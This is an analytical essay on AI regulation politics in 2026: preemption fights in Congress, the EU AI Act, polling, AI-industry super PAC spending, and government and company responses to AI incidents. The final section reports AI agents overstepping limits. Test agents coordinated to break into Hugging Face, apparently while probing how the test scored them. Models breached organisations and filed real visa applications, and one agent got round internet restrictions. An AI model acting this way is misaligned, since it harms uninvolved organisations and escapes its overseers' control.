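Most of the state laws exist because Congress hasn't acted. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026), but several senators who wanted the ban, including Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was instrumental in defeating it, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Republican governors, state attorneys general and groups concerned about children had also objected.

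A second attempt at preemption failed at the end of 2025, when Republican leaders couldn't attach it to the annual defence bill. Trump's December order followed, but it couldn't repeal any state law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act. Its framework, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or punish developers for what other people do with their models. States could still enforce general laws against fraud and decide where data centres go. This division of powers is bad for addressing advanced AI risk, since states would keep their powers over almost everything except the training of dangerous models.

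The companies and the White House had failed to get preemption for nothing, so its supporters began offering something in return. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes what large frontier developers would have had to accept:

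- a published plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the draft defined as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage;
- licensed independent auditors every six months, with access to records, staff and systems;
- fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

These duties were stricter than those in SB 53, which requires no audits. But they would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, and a company could reasonably hope to have more support in Congress by then.

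The later FRONTIER Act, by the same two representatives, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Read literally, it might let states require a licence or forbid a release, though courts could interpret it differently. But it covers the areas in which states have actually passed frontier laws.

The November 2026 midterms changed the bargaining by giving Democrats control of both chambers from January. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state rules but leave stronger ones alone. Her new version would also require audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. As of 1 December Obernolte hadn't signed on, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US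 Tech Policy Roundup*.

A floor would give companies much less of what they say they need. At a debate in Washington the same day, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said that "preemption for its own sake" was not the aim and that the industry wanted one consistent national standard. Under a floor, California could still go further than Congress, so companies would still face different rules in different states. A federal law with both a strict standard and full preemption could test Schruers's position. Companies that object only to inconsistency should accept such a law, while those that dislike strict rules would find other reasons to oppose it.

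Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, spoke against him. Fiefia had withdrawn his bill on safety protocols and incident reports earlier in the year and plans to reintroduce it. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes him calling three years "a lifetime in AI". Although he defends state power, he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, so he might accept a federal frontier law if Congress managed to pass one.

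Congress may not manage to pass a law. The Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 they normally need to end debate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. Unlike in 2025, deadlock now hurts the companies too, because California's and New York's laws remain in place while Congress argues.

### Brussels passed a law and then delayed it

The EU's AI Act attracted at least as much lobbying as any American bill. According to Transformer, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that two-thirds of European Parliament members' meetings about AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations. Google reportedly suggested copying a phrase from its own ethics guidelines into EU recommendations. Meta sent 134 pages of proposed changes. OpenAI worked to soften the Act while its executives publicly called for regulation. Late in 2023 the French, German and Italian governments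 proposed replacing binding duties on general-purpose models with codes of conduct, and Mistral's closeness to Emmanuel Macron nearly caused the Act to fail.

The Act still requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The industry had two-thirds of the meetings but did not get the outcome it wanted. Transformer's writer, who works in AI safety and was arguing for an alliance against the companies, concedes that the Act shows legislation can restrain them.

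The companies did better after the Act had passed. AI Now says the EU withdrew a planned law on AI liability in February 2025 and looked for ways to soften rules it had already adopted. It blames the industry, but also a rightward shift in European elections and pressure from Trump. In 2026 the EU adopted an "omnibus" of amendments that delayed the main duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Companies had asked for more time and had a decent argument for it, since the standards bodies were late with the technical guidance on how to comply.

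The omnibus left the existing duties on general-purpose models in force, and its delay mostly helps ordinary businesses that use AI to hire people or assess loans, which far outnumber frontier developers. This would be surprising if frontier developers had controlled the outcome.

### Rules stronger than disclosure and audits

No American legislature has required a licence to train a frontier model or ordered a pause. New York came closest to restricting release but then backed down. Some stronger rules exist on narrower subjects. Texas, under Republican control, has forbidden companies to develop AI that encourages people to kill themselves or commit crimes. The law passed with support from both parties, and few companies would want to campaign against it.

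The EU has gone furthest, with an AI Act that bans some uses, such as social scoring, and lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model or have it withdrawn from the market. That power could stop a dangerous release in Europe, but it doesn't directly prevent an American company from training the model in the United States.

In the United States, the strongest restraint on a frontier model came from the executive branch. In May 2026, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared a possible government clearance system for new models to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The scheme that emerged in June was voluntary. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) reports that the government also used export controls that month to stop the spread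 of Anthropic's Fable model because of its cybersecurity risks. The administration did this without asking Congress for a new law, after spending a year trying to prevent states from regulating AI development.

Anthropic's record lobbying budget had not prevented this. Companies apparently find it much easier to weaken a bill over months of hearings and amendments than to stop an official who already has the legal power to act and thinks the danger is urgent. Such orders are a poor substitute for legislation, though, because the president can lift one as quickly as he imposed it, and may be most tempted to do so for a company he likes.

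## Can public opposition outweigh industry money?

A president is less likely to lift such an order for a favoured company if voters would punish him for it. But the claim also holds that officials and firms have enough power to keep those voters from mobilising at all. Americans' vocal opposition to AI in 2026 is evidence against this, although much of it was about electricity bills, water and children, and far less was about training frontier models.

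### Wanting rules and voting for them

In September 2025 Gallup found that 80% of American adults thought the government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly as a result (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The question is better than most because it mentions a trade-off. But it combines safety with data security, so someone who worries only about leaked medical records can agree with it. It also doesn't specify a rule, so the answers reveal little about support for a licence or a pause.

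Pew found that 58% of adults were concerned the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to say they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In Britain, *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,911 adults, also found strong support for more active regulation. People in the seats that decide British elections held stronger views than the country as a whole on children's safety and national sovereignty.

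Salience was harder to judge than support. Days before the midterms, HR NEWS (2026), drawing largely on an Intercept investigation, noted that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Exit polling cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* then seemed to show the opposite, with 56% of voters calling AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit.

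Both findings can be right. A voter who ranks prices first and AI sixth may still call AI a major factor when a pollster asks about it directly. The 56% figure also covers data centres, which many people connect with their electricity bills, so some of these voters may have been voting on prices.

### Extinction came last

In a randomised trial in March 2026, the Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and measured how willing they were to act. On the lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

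*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), an earlier message test with 1,063 respondents, similarly found that messages about existential risk performed worst and those about jobs and children performed best. The March trial covered only Britain, although Social Change Lab had also proposed American experiments in its funding application.

These results fit poorly with the theory that power explains why so few people campaign against the risk of extinction. Participants were free to read about extinction, yet it moved them least. Lukes might reply that years of reassuring publicity had already shaped their reactions. But AI companies also promote the benefits of data centres, and environmental harm still scored highest. A simpler explanation is that people act on harms they can picture and think they can prevent.

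Campaigners can still talk about extinction. In experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK, Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings of extinction raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms. Such warnings may also work better on politicians than on the public. A team of three at the campaign group ControlAI used them to persuade more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures.

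### Three hundred marchers

PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest so far, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a planned data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. Signing is easier than marching, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable. But people also opposed data centres in person, and some towns had to move meetings outdoors to fit everyone in.

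More than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against data centres by the spring of 2026, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. By the midterms, 43 cities had voted to restrict data centres.

This is strong evidence against the idea that concentrated power always keeps people quiet, as U.S. Steel's power may have done in Gary. Residents could also win by persuading a single town council, but campaigners against extinction from AI can't win that way.

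But a company whose project is refused can propose it in another county. Most of the groups want lower bills, clean water or less noise, and wouldn't object to the same model being trained elsewhere. If enough towns refuse, computing power will become scarcer and more expensive for every developer. That would restrain frontier training somewhat, but only as a side effect, and a developer could respond by spending less on safety tests.

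### Leading the Future and Public First

Investors and executives responded to the threat of regulation by funding election campaigns. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It funds two other super PACs, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. A linked nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue ads and doesn't have to name its donors. The network wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. According to Citation Needed's tracker *Leading the Future*, which is built on federal filings, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the super PAC $50 million between them, and Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million.

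Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent $40 million in 2024 to help unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. Fairshake's advertisements discussed local voters' concerns rather than cryptocurrency. Leading the Future did the same. Its advertisements for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, called him a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. The first one praised technology investment and the race to beat China but didn't mention AI directly.

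The network's first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Think Big accused him of hypocrisy on immigration because he had worked for Palantir, a software company that has contracts with the immigration enforcement agency. Bores said he had left because of the company's work for that agency. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded Palantir.

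The network's advertisements didn't mention its views on AI, so it presumably wasn't confident that voters shared them. Avoiding the subject fits Culpepper's theory that business does best when voters aren't paying attention. A candidate who wins with such advertisements may owe the network a favour, but can't claim that voters endorsed its AI policy.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Public First supports disclosure requirements for frontier developers and export controls on chips, and opposes a federal override of state AI laws. The nonprofit Public First Action has ties to three super PACs: one supports Democrats, one supports Republicans and one supports both.

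Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that, a quarter of the total. In September Scripps News put the company's share at half, so either Anthropic gave much more over the summer or one of the figures is wrong. The Intercept reported that Anthropic had barred the use of its money on elections. This condition matters less than it seems to, because money given for lobbying frees other donations for campaigning.

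Voters would have struggled to trace the money on either side. Public First Action doesn't have to disclose its donors. The watchdog group Campaign Legal Center accuses Think Big and American Mission of using shell companies to hide their payments (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

### Why the spending figures differ

Press reports on the two networks differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they count different things.

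| What the figure counts | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Funds the network announced | $140 million | $80 million |
| Total spending in NDTV Profit's post-election report | at least $54 million | $63 million |
| Reported spending for or against federal candidates | $37.3 million | at least $26.4 million |
| Part of that spent on Bores | $8.2 million against | about $13.2 million for |

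The figures for spending on federal candidates are the most reliable, because committees must report them to the Federal Election Commission. The total for Leading the Future comes from Citation Needed. The total for Public First is the sum of $18.5 million from its Democratic arm, given in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), and $7.9 million from its Republican arm, given in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

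Much of the difference between Leading the Future's $54 million and its $37.3 million probably went on overheads and state elections. For example, it spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, which wouldn't appear in a count of federal races. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) shows that Think Big had spent $23.1 million by mid-October, but its spending on federal candidates had reached only $18.8 million by December.

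The $63 million figure comes from Public First itself, and the filings of its two party arms confirm less than half of it. The rest may include issue advertising and gifts to allies, such as the $3 million it gave to a committee supporting Scott Wiener in California, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Outsiders can't easily check how much the nonprofit spent.

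Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future announced $140 million, much more than its filings show. Its main committee raised about $50 million in 2025. The committee's quarterly filing, Leading the Future (2026), shows another $25.2 million by the end of March. Its total had barely grown by November. Some of the difference may be pledges that donors never paid, and some may be money given to the nonprofit.

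These sums were large for a single issue but small by the standards of the election. Fairshake spent $166 million and Elon Musk more than $445 million.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

Bores was not close to leading a crowded field when Leading the Future chose him as its first target, according to *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025). The attack boosted his campaign, and he told Semafor that the industry sounded terrified he would stand up to it. On 22 June 2026, *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) argued that Fairshake's methods had worked because few voters paid attention to cryptocurrency, whereas Americans were beginning to care intensely about AI. Bores lost the primary the next day. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 35% to 39.1% for Micah Lasher, a fellow assembly member.

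The AI industry's money doesn't obviously explain the result. Public First spent more for Bores than Leading the Future spent against him, and Fortune (2026) puts the support from all pro-safety super PACs at $19 million. But a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million for Lasher, bringing the total against Bores to about $18 million. Lasher also had endorsements from Governor Hochul and from Jerry Nadler, who was giving up the seat. The attacks may have caused Bores's defeat, or they may be why he came so close to winning.

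Leading the Future didn't gain an ally either. Lasher said on election night that he would not take his cues from either AI camp, and he supports a moratorium on data centres, which Bores does not. Dean Ball, quoted in an article reposted by Encode, wrote that it wasn't crazy to argue the network should have backed Bores.

The victory also cost the network donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said he would not give again. According to the Intercept, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and contested general-election races received only 5% of their direct spending. The Intercept attributes the low general-election spending to public hostility towards data centres and AI. The networks may also have thought their money went further in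 primaries, where voters know less about the candidates. Lack of money doesn't explain it, since Leading the Future still had $34 million near the end of the campaign.

### Why a win rate of 85% means little

Leading the Future, the industry's network, backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 (85%) won seats in Congress. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 (59%) won. These win rates are hard to compare because the two groups backed different kinds of candidates.

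Many of Leading the Future's candidates would have won anyway. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* describes it supporting Kevin Hern, the front-runner in Oklahoma's Republican Senate primary, and Julia Letlow, the favourite for a Senate seat in Louisiana, a solidly Republican state. If 40 of the 48 candidates had a 95% chance of winning without the network's help, and the other eight had an even chance, it could expect 42 wins without spending anything. Fairshake, the crypto group, had the same 85% win rate in 2024, winning 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000, but it was feared after its election, while Leading the Future was in retreat after its own.

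Most of the candidates that Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED analysis reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana each lost despite more than $500,000 in support. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* had called Flint's district reliably Republican.

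The network's most expensive defeat was in South Carolina, where Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Darline Graham, the Republican senator, lost with 46.5% of the vote. Reports of the network's spending on her range from just over $2 million to $5.2 million. The lowest figure covers only American Mission's spending, and some of the others were probably compiled before the last filings. The highest includes $2.5 million from Building the Future, a pro-data-centre committee that began advertising in mid-October and spent only on Graham, according to Transformer.

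Graham's defeat may not have been a vote against the AI industry, although *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, quotes Carson as saying it showed "being pro-data center can't help you". Democrats won across the country that night, so a senator who disliked data centres might have lost too. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, campaigned on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools, not on limits for frontier models.

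The wave helped some of Public First's candidates and hurt others. Two Democrats it backed, Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, won House seats, and Rutinel had made his law central to his campaign. Several of the Republicans Public First backed lost. Measuring what either network achieved would require comparing its candidates with similar candidates in similar districts who received nothing.

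There is better evidence that opposing data centres didn't hurt candidates. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio two years after Fairshake helped defeat him, and Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas, where Musk had spent about $224 million on Republicans. Miller and colleagues report that both used voters' unease about data centres in their campaigns. Even if the issue won them no votes, it was safe enough for a challenger to raise in a state that Republicans had long controlled.

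### Did the threat silence legislators?

A super PAC can deter legislators even if it loses elections, as Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 announcement may have done. In a Bloomberg report that the Los Angeles Times carried in February, Doug Calidas of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation said Democrats and Republicans were scared that Leading the Future would repeat Fairshake's success. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said after the election that Leading the Future had tried to intimidate them into "not sticking their necks out". Both work for groups that want tougher rules, and neither named a legislator who had dropped a bill out of fear.

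Candidates' public statements suggest the network had limited influence, even over those it backed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat backed with $1.1 million, called for "federal guardrails" after his election. Donalds supported state AI regulation. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat backed with nearly $600,000, stressed American competitiveness, but the network may have chosen him because he already held that view.

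Fear could still have kept some people silent. A legislator who decides not to draft a bill leaves as little trace as Bachrach and Baratz's silent professor. Researchers could look for this effect by checking whether members who faced a serious primary challenge sponsored fewer AI bills after August 2025 than members in safer positions. They could also interview legislative staff, who might privately admit that fear influenced a member's decisions even if the member would deny it.

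Leading the Future's threat to candidates was narrower than its publicity suggested. According to Citation Needed, the group spent $8.2 million opposing federal candidates, essentially all of it against Bores. It did not mount similar campaigns against Wiener or Rutinel. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser who now works at a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI spending. He wants that to be true, but the election results give members some reason to fear voters more.

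The network may be able to stop a federal law without frightening many members of Congress. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes to pass the Senate. His donors want Congress to override state laws, and that would need 60 votes too.

### Technology money on both sides

Anthropic and its staff helped to pay for the campaign against Leading the Future, so wealthy technology interests were not united against regulation. Industry spending may even have helped to mobilise people, which is close to the opposite of what we would expect if corporate power were an obstacle to mobilising. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that industry-backed groups made AI a more visible issue for voters.

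But a movement that depends on a company can lose its funding when the company's interests change. Anthropic sells frontier models, and disclosure requirements add little to its work because it already publishes safety reports. Its executives may fear a catastrophe, as Amodei says he does, but they are unlikely to pay for a campaign to shut down their own business.

Neither network campaigned for a pause or a ban, and Public First didn't always back the candidates who wanted the heaviest regulation. In North Carolina it spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs a Democratic commission on AI, defeat a progressive challenger. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Public First's Democratic arm had spent about $1 million against Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, and that both networks opposed progressives who wanted relatively heavy regulation. Citation Needed's *Networks*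 shows no Public First spending against Democrats up to July, so the $1 million may have gone to supporting one of Jackson's rivals.

This pattern fits Bachrach and Baratz's account of power. Two wealthy groups fought publicly over whether states may require disclosure and audits, while proposals to stop frontier training attracted no comparable funding. The polls and trials suggest this was also because few voters were asking for a halt. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded in June to counter Leading the Future, spent more than $1 million against Flint and a similar sum against a Democratic congressman in California, and both lost. The group could give campaigners a source of support besides Public First. Its founder, Shaunna Thomas, credited the election results to a revolt against data centres and did not mention the danger of losing control of AI.

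## Did the AI incidents of 2026 change what governments and firms did?

Before Americans voted in November 2026, AI agents (which carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions) had broken into several organisations that nobody had told them to attack. 2026 is therefore a test of whether a warning event (an accident or near miss visible enough to change what people demand) can weaken the coalition of officials and firms.

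In the worst case, between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test awarded points. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI realised four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

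Other cases came out over the following months. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another case, which Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August.

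Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepts that it did minimal economic damage. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the whole internet by hijacking computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Reporting laws did little to reveal these cases. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of them from AI companies, victims, independent researchers and government testers. Trade groups had fought California's disclosure law in 2025. State officials said the Hugging Face attack, the most alarming incident of 2026, fell below the law's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

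### Which responses bind anyone

The table covers the main American responses up to early December 2026.

| Response | Does it bind the firms? | Who enforces it? | Cost to the firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training and testing | No | Each company | Weeks of work and, for OpenAI, a shelved release |
| Evaluators work inside the companies | No | Each company | Outsiders see confidential work |
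| White House accord | No | Boards, and auditors the companies hire | Fees and staff time |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | It can compel them to hand over evidence | The commission and the courts | Legal fees, possibly penalties |
| Senate inquiry into OpenAI | Only if senators issue a subpoena | The Senate and the courts | Legal fees and embarrassment |
| White House task force demands incident reports | Not by law so far | Nobody yet | Staff time and bad publicity |
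| California proposes shutdown powers and limits on self-improving AI | Not unless they become law | The state | Testing, slower research, possible shutdowns |

### Employees ask for brakes

On 28 July, 12 days after Hugging Face announced the breach, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

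A launch-day copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Some of those 267 may have feared for their careers, although Anthropic endorsed the statement. Its endorsement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cited the company's June research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. The endorsement didn't mention Hugging Face, so the attack may have drawn attention to a campaign that would have happened anyway.

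The signatories gave up very little, since a company can support tools for slowing down later while training as fast as it can now. Still, their request fits the race account well. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that progress might soon have to slow but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

### The companies pause

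The firms sacrificed more by pausing some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted hacking tests by outside evaluators and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

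OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that the company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for these models after an agent in training got round limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

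No law required any of this. The pause is evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, which says that competition prevents any company from stopping alone, even briefly. But OpenAI decided when to stop, and it will also decide when to resume, since it said it would do so once it was confident in its new safeguards. It may also have paused out of ordinary prudence, because a company whose agents break into other businesses may face lawsuits and lose customers.

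### Amodei asks for a slower pace

On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier developer with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators, but Amodei said parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

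Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the proposal but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents involved were running in an internal test. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

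Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying on 15 September that the industry didn't need to slow down together because Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His argument works for a company that finds a problem before release and is willing to lose time, but not for a less careful competitor. Meta's chief scientist had signed the employees' statement in July, so people within Meta disagreed too.

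Others questioned whether Amodei should set the pace. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's progress could protect the companies already in front, much as Stigler would expect. Amodei himself wrote that coordination could buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a good reason to scrutinise any rule he proposes, though a leading company can also be right that everyone is going too fast.

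The attack changed what firms wanted less than it might seem. Anthropic had proposed binding rules in June, before the attack. As The Decoder describes the plan, a government agency could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft, and only the largest developers would have duties. OpenAI's website hosted a blueprint for a federal framework with audits and tests for severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised it the same month for assuming foundations that didn't yet exist. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The word "national" matters because OpenAI had long wanted federal rules to replace those of the states.

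Amodei did change his mind about slowing AI development. He wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He said he now wanted one partly because of the Hugging Face attack and partly because AI was playing a growing role in building its successors.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development. Evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by then. He still called a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but a legal speed limit would go far beyond the disclosure laws that states have passed.

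### Trump prefers self-policing

On 3 September the sponsors of the main state laws on frontier AI called the incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). But by 14 September Trump had said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). He answered Amodei's call by saying that whoever wins AI wins. China's state-run *Global Times*, which Alberto quotes, called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from global AI governance.

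On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies promised to

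- monitor what their models can do, including whether they hack into systems they shouldn't;
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- bring in an outside auditor or evaluator;
- put an independent committee of the board in charge of fixing problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Asked why the rules weren't tougher, he replied that the executives "love" America, according to Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does say that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

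The accord has some value because it promises outside audits, which California's legislators had dropped from their 2025 law. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will "aim to" meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). However, an auditor who depends on a company for work has reason to be lenient, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a date. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by the former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, is more favourable, arguing that self-regulation can be effective but that safety and public trust also require the government's involvement.

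### Investigators and a task force

The inquiries have more legal force. On 30 September an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). But Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have caused it. The attack did prompt Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, to open an inquiry into OpenAI in September. Democrats will take control of the Senate in January and can then pursue or drop that inquiry.

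Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it was due to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report to the president, so its report is due in early or mid-February 2027, depending on when the 120 days began. It will consider whether laboratories should have a legal duty to report security breaches and what excessive regulation might cost, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

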